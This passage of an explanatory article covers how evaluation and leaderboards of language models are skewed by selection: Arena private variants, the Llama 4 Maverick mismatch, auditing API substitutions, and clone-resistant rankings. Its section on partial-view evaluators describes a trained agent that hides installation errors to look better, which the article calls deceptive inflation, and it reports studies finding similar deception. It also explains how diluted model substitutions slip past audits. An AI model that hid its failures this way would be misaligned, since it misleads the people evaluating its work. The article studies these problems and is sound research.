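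Weighting makes the scores more stable, but it can't make them equal to people's average preferences. If A wins 60% of comparisons against another answer, every annotator may choose A 60% of the time, or half may choose it 99.9% of the time and the other half 20.1%. The win rate is the same in both cases, but the average gap in log-odds is nearly seven times larger when the annotators are divided. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average for every population, even with only two annotators and unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for RLHF and DPO.

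### When the model influences the questions

If a developer keeps collecting comparisons during training, each round of training changes which answers people compare in the next. Suppose a model initially writes C in 30% of its answers. B gets the highest score, so training makes B more common and C rarer. Once C falls below 20%, new comparisons favour A, even though people's preferences haven't changed. The final model may then depend on when the developer stops and on whether the reward model still uses the old comparisons.

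Like AutoEval, an algorithm that chooses which answers people compare can leave its own mistakes uncorrected. If Asghari and colleagues' hundred networks all misjudge some style of answer in the same way, the algorithm is unlikely to ask people about it. The algorithm also chooses the two answers jointly, and Gölz and colleagues found no upper limit on distortion for this kind of sampling. Their proof shows only that some joint sampling schemes can have unlimited distortion, and nobody has shown that this one does.

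### Evaluators who see part of the work

People who compare two outputs may see only part of what the model did. For example, a ChatGPT user can rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model read to write it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the effects of training when evaluators have to guess about the parts they can't see.

One of their examples is a software agent that installs a program while the evaluator sees only the log. The agent can run the installation normally or suppress its error messages. It can also skip the installation. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the outcomes have these invented values:

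| Outcome | True value | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Successful installation | 10 | A success message |
| Failure with a visible error | 0 | An error message |
| Failure with the error hidden | −1 | Nothing |
| No attempt | 4 | Nothing |

A normal installation is worth 5 on average, and hiding errors reduces this to 4.5. Suppose an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is only a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure. She values the empty log at 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−1), or 3, so hiding errors appears to be worth 6.5. Training on her choices therefore rewards hiding errors, unless she thinks that more than 80% of empty logs hide a failure.

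Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation normally prints no message. An evaluator who assumes that no message means the agent did nothing will reward the agent for printing long logs, even though she would rather not read them.

Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation, in which the model looks better by making people overestimate its work more, and overjustification, in which it does worse work so that people underestimate it less. They prove that at least one must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best to evaluators differs from the behaviour that is best. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that what happened fully determines what evaluators see. It doesn't require the model to intend to deceive.

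The paper's experiments use these small examples and a simulated evaluator, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how common the problem is. For evidence from actual training, the paper cites Denison and colleagues (2024) and Wen and colleagues (2024), who found deceptive behaviour after training on feedback from evaluators with limited view or time. It also mentions an earlier case where people misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

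A developer who knew what evaluators believe about the hidden parts could account for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where ordinary training had failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. In practice, a developer would have to estimate those beliefs, which differ from person to person. Evaluators' choices also leave out some information altogether. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so a developer can't learn how people value those two outcomes separately from any number of choices between logs. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the model about what they can't see, or combining many cheap judgments of partial records with a few expensive judgments of complete ones.

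## Can outsiders tell what was tested and what was left out?

Outsiders can sometimes show that the version of a model that got a high score isn't the version people can use. They have much more trouble telling how many other versions the developer tried, because discarded versions leave little or nothing to examine.

### Llama 4 on Arena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model in April 2025. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 but credited it to "an experimental chat version". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score put Maverick second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

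The model that people could download differed from the ranked one. The ranked entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta's fine print described it as "optimized for conversationality". Researchers reading the documentation noticed the difference within days. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users also noticed that the downloaded model didn't write the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the ranked one.

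The Verge found nothing in Arena's rules that explicitly prohibited this. But two days after the release, Arena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to update the policy. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder reported that in these battles, this version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

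Arena then added the downloadable version to the site for people to vote on, as Willison recorded. The Decoder reported that it ranked 32nd on April 12. Testing the released version measured the mismatch directly, though the fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality, since the gaps between Arena scores are often small. The test couldn't show how Meta had chosen the experimental version or how its other private variants had scored.

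Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that it experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimized for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In a podcast interview that Willison quoted on May 1, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that "could be way at the top" of Arena. He said the released model had no such tuning.

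Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in an interview with the Financial Times. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, as quoted by The Decoder. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* adds his explanation that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This is one executive's account, not a company statement, but it fits what Meta had already disclosed about Arena.

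### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

The Maverick mismatch was unusually easy to check because Meta had disclosed the customization and anyone could run the released model. With a closed model, customers send text to the provider and get only text back. The same model can answer a question differently each time, so an auditor has to compare many answers to tell whether two models differ.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The auditor sends the same prompts to two endpoints and measures how similar the answers are, on average. The square of the MMD is

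similarity within endpoint 1 + similarity within endpoint 2 − 2 × similarity between them

If both endpoints serve the same model in the same way, answers from different endpoints are as similar as answers from the same one, so the result is zero, apart from chance variation. Suppose instead that one endpoint answers "yes" 70% of the time and the other 50%, and both otherwise answer "no". If matching answers count as 1 and different ones as 0, the result is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08.

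A provider can hide a substitution by mixing the two models. If the first endpoint sends a fifth of its requests to the second model, it answers "yes" 66% of the time, and the squared MMD from its original behaviour is 0.0032. Replacing a share p of the answers multiplies the squared MMD by p², so replacing a fifth reduces it to a twenty-fifth of its value under full replacement. In the experiments in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, replacing 20% of the answers reduced the chance of detection to about 5%, which was also the test's false-alarm rate, so the test did no better than guessing.

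*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a different test, in which the auditor runs the claimed model herself to generate reference answers, then finds where the provider's answer ranks among them on a numerical score. If the provider runs the claimed model in the same way, every rank is equally likely. In trials with five open-weight models, the test detected complete replacement of the model more reliably than MMD did.

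Honest providers can also cause a problem by serving the same model with different settings. They choose the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, and they may add a system prompt. Both affect the text the model produces.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such settings from real substitutions. The auditor runs the claimed model on each returned answer and calculates the surprisal of every token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. She then adds these up across the answer:

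z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of surprisal)

If the claimed model wrote the answer, z should be close to a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The auditor picks the temperature that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero, because an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together. She then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more of them than the claimed model produces under a range of honest settings.

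On 26 honest endpoints serving two open-weight models, the method's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 set-ups. The company's adapted versions of the two older tests had no chance of detecting it in the set-ups where the company compared them.

API-TAIL also failed badly in one case, where the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and the substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served by its own developer. With the settings an ordinary user would get, the method never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. When another provider served the same substitute, the method detected a 10% substitution 69% of the time. Developers often choose among sibling versions of one model on Arena, and these could be just as hard to tell apart.

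API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. They can instead use fingerprinting, sending specially written questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this method to test "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Of the 24 endpoints they fingerprinted at three services, 11 failed and another three differed substantially from the official model.

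Some performance differences were very large. On MedQA, a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the shadow APIs. A researcher who used a shadow API would have published a misleading result about Gemini without selecting anything.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't prove a service replaced the model, because an unstable service can also score low. A fingerprint that matches another model is stronger evidence of substitution but still not proof. An endpoint that passes testing could also switch models the next day.

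All of these methods need answers from the model in question. While a private variant is on Arena, outsiders can collect some, as Singh and colleagues did with a program. After the developer withdraws it, outsiders can't send it more questions.

### How many hidden tries could a lead survive?

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden versions there would have to be before luck became a plausible explanation for a model's published lead over a rival. They don't try to find those versions.

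Suppose a developer privately scores k sibling versions and publishes the best. The published lead is then

M = max(S₁, …, S_k) − S_rival

where S is a score. Trying more versions inflates M through luck, but less so if the siblings are alike. On a fixed test, similar models tend to get the same questions right, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together. Exact copies that always give the same answers would all get the same score, and testing 27 of them would be no better than testing one.

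Yang and Chen describe this similarity by the correlation between the siblings' scores, which is 0 if their luck is unrelated and 1 if it is identical. They then assume the worst case in which the developer has no real advantage, with every sibling exactly as good as the rival. If z is the published lead divided by its standard error, the chance of the best sibling leading by at least that much is

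P = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^k]

H is the luck shared by all the siblings' leads, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(x) is the chance that such a draw falls below x. The correlation between the siblings' leads is r. This equals the correlation between the siblings' scores if each sibling's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's, roughly the typical correlation between different developers' models on the board Yang and Chen studied. The claim survives if P is at most 5%.

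An outsider knows neither k, the number of hidden tries, nor the correlation. Yang and Chen therefore calculate the largest k that a claim can survive at each assumed correlation and plot the results. In their example, a claim survives up to 17 hidden tries if every pair of siblings has a correlation of at least 0.56. It wouldn't survive 27 tries at a correlation of 0.56. Every pair must meet this minimum because an average could hide one sibling that differed from the rest and gave the developer an extra chance of a lucky score.

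The next table covers the case of 27 tested versions, the number Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta, and a correlation of 0.5 with the rival. If the developer had tested only one version, a z of 1.645 would be enough.

| Lowest correlation between siblings | z needed after 27 tries | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.707 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
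| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

In these scenarios, 27 correlated tries raise the bar as much as 5 to 19 independent ones.

### An audit of published leads

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired ranking of openly available models by their average accuracy on six fixed tests. They examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different developers. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence of a real advantage, even if the developer had tested only one version. The median z was 0.17, and a lead at least that large would occur 43% of the time between two equally good models.

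This shows only that the test couldn't separate the models, which may still have differed in quality. Models next to each other on a ranking also have the smallest gaps, so the test would do better at separating models further apart.

Hidden selection could therefore change the verdict on only three of the 394 claims. The leading model's lead had a z of 2.61. In the simplest calculation, that lead was still supported with up to 17 tries at a correlation of 0.56, as in the example. When Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in the quantities they had estimated, it was supported with only up to eight. The third-placed model's lead, with a z of 1.81, was no longer supported at three tries.

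The second-placed model was too similar to its rival for the method to work at that correlation. A cruder correction, which multiplies the chance of a lucky result by the number of tries, still supported its lead. On a later version of the board, the fourth-placed model had a z of 3.01, and its lead was still supported after correcting for 27 tries in every version of the calculation the researchers used in their main audit.

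The correlation between siblings is hard to choose even when all of them are public. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 questions from GSM8K, a mathematics test. Across all the questions, the typical correlation between siblings was 0.90. But if a leaderboard weights the two tests equally, most of the random variation in its scores comes from GSM8K, which is shorter and on which these siblings agreed much less. With equal weights, the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46.

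That figure is based on luck in the individual questions. When Yang and Chen instead treated MMLU's choice of subjects as partly luck, the correlation rose to 0.92. An outsider therefore has to guess how similar the hidden siblings are and decide which kind of luck to correct for.

Arena doesn't use fixed questions, and votes on one model come mostly from different battles than votes on other models from the same provider. In a trial on 135,632 public Arena battles, Yang and Chen found almost no correlation between the scores of models from the same provider. If that holds for private variants, their similarity does little to limit how much each extra variant tested inflates the winning score.

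The first-placed model in that trial had a z of 2.47, which is high enough for a single test but not after 27 tries. Another lead near the top had a z of 3.9, which is high enough even after 27 tries. The experimental Maverick's lead had a z of only 1.0, so it wouldn't have counted as evidence of a real advantage even if Meta had tested nothing else. The trial didn't reproduce Arena's full scoring method, and Yang and Chen present it only as an illustration.

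Their method can't prove that hidden testing happened or estimate how much there was. A lead can fail the test even if the developer tried only one model, and a lead that passes when 17 tries are assumed may be the best of 100. The calculation also assumes that the developer had a fixed set of candidates. If the developer used the first results to train better ones, the guarantee no longer applies. That could easily happen on Arena, where a developer can see how one private variant did before entering the next.

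### Scores that fall after release

Fresh votes should gradually remove the luck from a winning score. In the earlier example of 27 versions with a true spread of 15 points, the score's expected fall was only about 2 points after 2,000 fresh votes. Chance in the votes would typically move that score about 4 points up or down, so an outsider couldn't tell from one model's fall that it had been selected from several versions.

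Averaging across many models would provide better evidence. With 100 such models, luck would typically move the average change by only about 0.4 points, so a fall of 2 points would stand out. But scores can also fall for innocent reasons, such as new rivals, a change in the mix of prompts, votes dropped by Arena, or a developer changing the model behind an endpoint. Outsiders would therefore need to know which models had been privately tested and compare them with models that hadn't.

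A falling rank is even weaker evidence. The downloadable Maverick was 32nd on April 12, and Dwarkesh Patel put it at 35th when he interviewed Zuckerberg. Three newer models entering above it could have caused that drop without any change in Maverick's score. The downloadable Maverick also wasn't the version that had scored 1417, so its fall doesn't help us tell whether luck had inflated that score.

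Nor does a steady score show that a developer tested only one version, since a real gain survives any number of fresh votes.

Public submission records are another possible clue. Yang and Chen counted 10,019 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard from 1,663 organizations. About 68% of the organizations had submitted at least two models, and 3.2% had submitted at least 27. But these counts don't show how much selection took place, because an organization may have built its public entries for different purposes and tested each one once, or may have discarded other models in private.

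## Rules and ranking methods against selection

Outsiders can rarely reconstruct what a developer tested and discarded, so most remedies have to be applied while people are still voting. A platform can restrict what developers may hide, or calculate its ranking so that extra entries give no advantage. Researchers who run their own studies can go further and sample the outputs themselves.

### Five recommendations for Arena

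Singh and colleagues proposed five changes that they considered urgent. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, came out a year later:

| Recommendation | Arena's April 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Applies to public models only; developers can still withdraw private variants |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per provider | No limit except Arena's capacity |
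| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Favour the pairs of models whose results are most uncertain | Roughly equal chances, with extra exposure for new or leading models |
| List every removed model | A public list of retired models |

Of these proposals, Arena has come closest to adopting the last, and its changelog now links to a record of retirements on GitHub. Singh and colleagues also wanted the record to include models that Arena had stopped showing without formally retiring them. Arena promises to list models "retired from battle mode", which may not cover a model whose chance of appearing has dropped almost to zero.

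To make removals equal across groups, Singh and colleagues suggested retiring the lowest-ranked 30% of each group once the scores settle. This would keep open models on the site, but if the proprietary models were stronger overall, Arena would have to retire some that were better than the open models it kept. The audit found only a modest difference between the groups in the share of inactive models, so this proposal is probably the least pressing of the five.

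Arena has changed its sampling rule at least once since the audit. Under the *LMArena Leaderboard Policy* dated September 8 (LMArena, 2025), public models appeared more often if they had higher scores or wider confidence intervals. Favoring wider intervals resembled the active sampling that the critics wanted. By April 2026, Arena had switched to giving models roughly equal chances of appearing. An undated, apparently later policy no longer mentions new or leading models, and allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Equal chances are a fairer starting point, but outsiders can't check how Arena uses such broad exceptions unless it publishes how often it shows each model. Singh and colleagues suggested a quarterly report, but Arena doesn't promise one in either 2026 policy.

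### How the rules on private tests changed

Under LMSYS's 2024 policy, developers could test unreleased models anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw, and they still can. Arena has mostly changed other rules. In 2024, the provider of a public model could ask to see its score a day before everyone else. Arena had removed that option by September 2025, and by April 2026 it had added the rule against stopping a public model's test.

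LMSYS also promised in 2024 to release data on models that had never appeared in the ranking, with each model labelled "anonymous". Singh and colleagues found that Arena removed private battles from the data it released. In a 2025 version of the policy, LMArena said only that it "may" release such data, and the April 2026 policy doesn't mention releasing it. The shared label would have shown how many votes went to models the public never saw, but outsiders couldn't have used it to count the variants.

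In 2025, Arena promised provisional scores only for private tests of more than ten models at once, so a test of ten variants would have been exempt. With 3,000 votes each, the best of ten identical versions scores about 10 points too high, compared with 14 for the best of 50, so the exemption would have left much of this inflation uncorrected. Arena's September policy dropped both the exemption and the promised threshold of 2,000 fresh votes, and a "preliminary" tag appeared on the ranking ten days later. The tag now applies to every privately tested model until it receives "enough" fresh votes, a number Arena decides.

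Arena took longer to adopt the rule prompted by Llama 4. In April 2025, as Willison recorded, it said it was updating its policies, but its September policy still didn't require developers to confirm that the tested and released models were the same. The April 2026 policy requires this for models that enter the ranking before their general release. The developer must announce the release publicly, make the model available in Arena's chat, and confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the public version differs or isn't available within two weeks of the score, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

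The policy doesn't explain how Arena would discover a difference, and the available tests can miss a switch between sibling models. But a written statement makes a mismatch harder to excuse as a misreading of the rules. A developer disappointed by its early score could also decide not to release the model, and the score would then disappear from the ranking, though readers would already have seen it. Arena has published the history of its rankings as the *Arena Leaderboard Dataset*, which should make it easier to find published scores that later disappeared.

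### The case against publishing everything

Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, since it lets visitors try models in development and keeps those models anonymous before launch. Publishing every score permanently could undermine these uses. Rivals could use the scores to estimate how good a company's next model will be, and the ranking would fill with models nobody can use. Developers who disliked the exposure could hire private panels of evaluators instead, and the public would learn even less about how many versions they had tried.

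Publishing all 27 scores wouldn't make the highest one any less inflated by luck. But readers could see how many versions the developer tested and how much their scores varied, and could then estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck.

For that, readers need little more than the number of variants and the spread of their scores. Arena could publish both after release without naming the discarded models. Singh and colleagues also asked for the number of variants, including those from earlier tests. Publishing both figures would address most of their complaint about hidden selection and place little burden on developers, but the April policy doesn't require it.

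A limit on variants has a different drawback, which is that it also reduces genuine improvement. In the earlier example, the versions' true scores had a spread of 15 points and each version received 3,000 votes. Cutting the number of versions from 27 to three would lower the noise gain from about 5 points to 2 and the real gain from 28 points to 12, so most of the reduction would be in genuine improvement, as Arena would argue. Fairness is a better reason for a limit, because small developers would get the same number of tries as large ones and more battles would be left for other developers' models.

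A loosely worded limit is also easy to get around. Singh and colleagues suggest a maximum of three variants at a time in one place and a maximum per model launch in another. Under the first rule, a developer could test 27 variants in nine batches. If each variant collected 400 votes a day, a batch would reach Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes in two and a half days, and all nine would take just over three weeks. A limit per launch would prevent this, but a developer could still compare hundreds of versions with an automatic score, such as Arena's AutoEval, and send only the three highest scorers to voters.

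### Making extra entries worthless

Hays and colleagues try to remove the reward for entering clones, which are identical or nearly identical copies of a model submitted as separate candidates. A platform can't easily recognize clones of closed models, so they looked for a ranking method that works without identifying them.

A clone collects its own votes, so chance affects its score separately from the original's. Suppose 20 developers each enter one equally good model, giving each a 5% chance of coming first. If one developer enters ten copies instead, it has 10 of the 29 models, and its chance rises to 34%. Adding a clone also gives every other model a new opponent, which can help or hurt the developer that entered it. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect is small when there are many models and many votes. In that case, an extra copy helps if the model has a real chance of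 winning a ranking that its developer cares about and isn't already sure to win.

They estimated the benefit of cloning by treating Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026, as the true scores and simulating votes on up to five clones of each model. On some rankings, a single clone raised certain models by seven places or more. The gains were largest on the Expert, Coding and Multiturn rankings, where the average pair of models had fewer than 30 votes, and much smaller on the main text ranking. Models at the top gained almost nothing, partly because they had few places left to climb. Cloning mainly helped models in the crowded middle of the table, although these may be competing for first place among, say, open-weight or cheap models.

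The proposed method, You-Rank-We-Rank, has each developer rank its own models in advance. The platform calculates Bradley–Terry scores from the votes as usual, then corrects them:

corrected score of a model = lowest fitted score among that model and all those its developer ranked above it

Suppose a developer ranks its models A, B, C from best to worst, and their fitted scores are 1210, 1225 and 1190. The corrected scores are 1210, 1210 and 1190. B loses 15 points because its fitted score was higher than A's, contrary to the developer's ranking. That ranking also breaks the tie, so A finishes ahead of B.

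Under this rule, a developer's highest corrected score always belongs to the model it ranked first, so a clone ranked lower can't raise it. In the earlier example of two versions that were each equally likely to score 1190 or 1210, the better of the two averaged 1205. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the developer's top score averages 1200, the same as if it had entered only one version. The team that entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B would have had to rank one of them first before knowing which would score 1069.

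Taking the lowest score rather than averaging is important. ICML, a machine-learning conference, has tried a similar method in which authors rank their own papers, but it averages review scores that contradict the authors' ranking. In the example, averaging would give the developer a top score of 1202.5, so the clone would still bring half of its original advantage.

Hays and colleagues prove that a developer who does anything other than enter each distinct model once can gain at most an amount of order 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair of models. Quadrupling the votes would halve this limit. The developer's gain is measured in its chances of winning the rankings it values. The guarantee holds however developers rank their models, but it requires a large number of models, and the proof doesn't give a numerical limit that Arena could apply to a ranking with 30 votes per pair.

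The simulations are more informative about rankings of that size. With You-Rank-We-Rank, clones brought almost no benefit on average, although a few models still rose by about two places because their opponents changed. The overall ranking was also closer to the true one than the standard method's, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models.

Those results assumed that developers knew the true order of their own models. When the researchers added errors, You-Rank-We-Rank stayed more accurate until the errors amounted to about one swap per model. In a ranking of 300 models, 300 swaps put the average model only one or two places out of position. Developers might easily make errors that large when their models are nearly equal.

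Developers may also have a reason to misreport the order. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight one, but only the open-weight model has a chance of winning a ranking the company cares about. If the company honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will lower the open-weight model's score too. One variant of the method avoids this by correcting scores separately within each ranking, though two models may then be ordered differently in different rankings. Another variant ignores the developer's order when the models' confidence intervals don't overlap, so an honest mistake can't override clear evidence from voters.

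You-Rank-We-Rank wouldn't have stopped the practice that started the dispute over Arena, because a developer who tests 27 variants privately and enters only one has nothing to rank. Hays and colleagues even recommend that developers test privately to learn the order of their own models, provided the platform excludes the private votes from the public ranking. Arena doesn't fully meet that condition. Its preliminary scores can include votes from the private test, and its policies don't specify whether it drops those votes once enough new ones arrive.

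The method is more relevant to models that appear publicly side by side. In July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to the same four rankings at two effort settings, "high" and "max". If voters can't tell the settings apart on some ranking, the model gets two chances to score well there by luck, even if nobody intended it. With You-Rank-We-Rank, Anthropic would have to choose which setting to back.

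A determined developer could still enter clones one at a time, ranking each new one above the last, until one got a lucky score. Further votes would gradually bring that score down, but the developer would benefit from it until then. Hays and colleagues also assume that all voters share one set of preferences. If they don't, scores still depend on which rivals enter. Fleisig and colleagues' harmonic weighting is meant to reduce this dependence.

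Hays and colleagues mention the simpler alternative of grouping models into classes instead of ranking them individually. A few points gained by luck would then help a developer only if they moved its model into a higher class.

### A protocol for an ordinary study

A team comparing two chat assistants can avoid many of these problems because it doesn't have to let the developers choose anything. Before collecting any answers, it should write down the exact model versions, the system prompts and other settings, the source of the questions, the number of answers per question, and the rules for excluding an answer. If it wants to try several versions, it can pick one using an initial set of questions and evaluate that version on a new set.

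The evaluators should then put the questions to the models themselves and keep the first answer to each, unless the product normally selects among several. If the developer supplies a file of finished answers, the evaluators should draw a random sample from it. They also need to set the random seed, which determines the draw, by a method nobody can influence, such as the result of a public lottery on a date named in the plan. Otherwise someone could try many seeds and keep the most flattering sample. If grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring of 20 random samples of 100 answers will overstate the mean grade by about 0.3 points on average.

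With a log of every attempt, including refusals and errors, a team can check whether exclusions could have changed the result. Suppose a team runs 400 comparisons and drops 40 because an assistant returned an error. Assistant A wins 198 of the remaining 360, or 55%. If all 40 errors were A's and the team counted them as losses, A would win only 49.5%. The team should publish both figures, especially if customers would run into the same errors.

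A team that has good reasons to show people selected answers, such as the high cost of expert graders, can measure the effect of the selection by adding a random control sample. For each of 100 questions, it could have people grade the picker's choice and a randomly drawn answer, without telling them which is which. If the picked answers average 7.8 and the random ones 6.9, selection raised the average grade by 0.9 points. If grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the grades of two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 0.6 to 1.2. The team should report the gap alongside the headline score.

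Finally, the team should publish how many versions it tried, how many answers it generated and excluded, and how many comparisons it ran. Readers can use these numbers to correct for bias, although publishing them doesn't remove it. For example, someone using Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve could enter the actual number of versions instead of guessing.

| Stage | Safeguard | Bias that can remain |
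|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name it in advance, or choose it and then collect fresh grades | Some developers had more versions to choose from |
| Settings | Use and record the settings that customers get | The provider may change the model later |
| Questions | Draw them at random from real use | They reflect the people who asked them |
| Answers | Evaluators draw them | The developer may recognize the test and treat it differently |
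| Failures | Log them all and follow rules set in advance | Unclear cases need judgement |
| Automatic filter | Give every answer a known chance of human grading, and weight the grades | The estimate may be less precise |
| Rivals | Fix the list and the number of comparisons per pair | The ranking may differ with other rivals |
| Publication | Register the plan and publish all planned results | Earlier unregistered tests may stay hidden |

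### Preregistration and datasheets

Preregistration means depositing a dated study plan with a public registry before collecting data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for it and offers lists of questions for different kinds of NLP study.

The best evidence that registering outcomes in advance matters comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a United States health institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, such as the quality of the standard treatments that new drugs had to beat, but a drop that large suggests that choosing outcomes afterwards helped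 produce some of the earlier successes.

Registration works poorly if nobody compares the paper with the plan. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had misreported outcomes badly enough to need a correction letter. Registration has an additional weakness in AI evaluation, because a developer can test a model on a few hundred questions in an afternoon and register the study only if it expects to win, while a medical team can't easily run a whole trial in secret before registering it. Testing in advance is harder when an outside evaluator writes new questions.

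The Human Evaluation Datasheet (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) is a form for describing experiments in which people judge a language system. Researchers record how many outputs people evaluated and how those outputs were selected, with separate options for random and manual selection. A reader could therefore tell from one line whether someone had picked the outputs by hand.

Many published papers leave out these details. Belz and colleagues (2023) searched for earlier human evaluations to repeat. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* reports that only 13% of the papers were practical to repeat and had enough information available, even with help from their authors. That figure covers all obstacles, so it doesn't show how often papers fail to explain how they chose outputs. A completed datasheet would fill many gaps, but it records what the researchers say they did, and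 readers would still need the log of attempts to check it.
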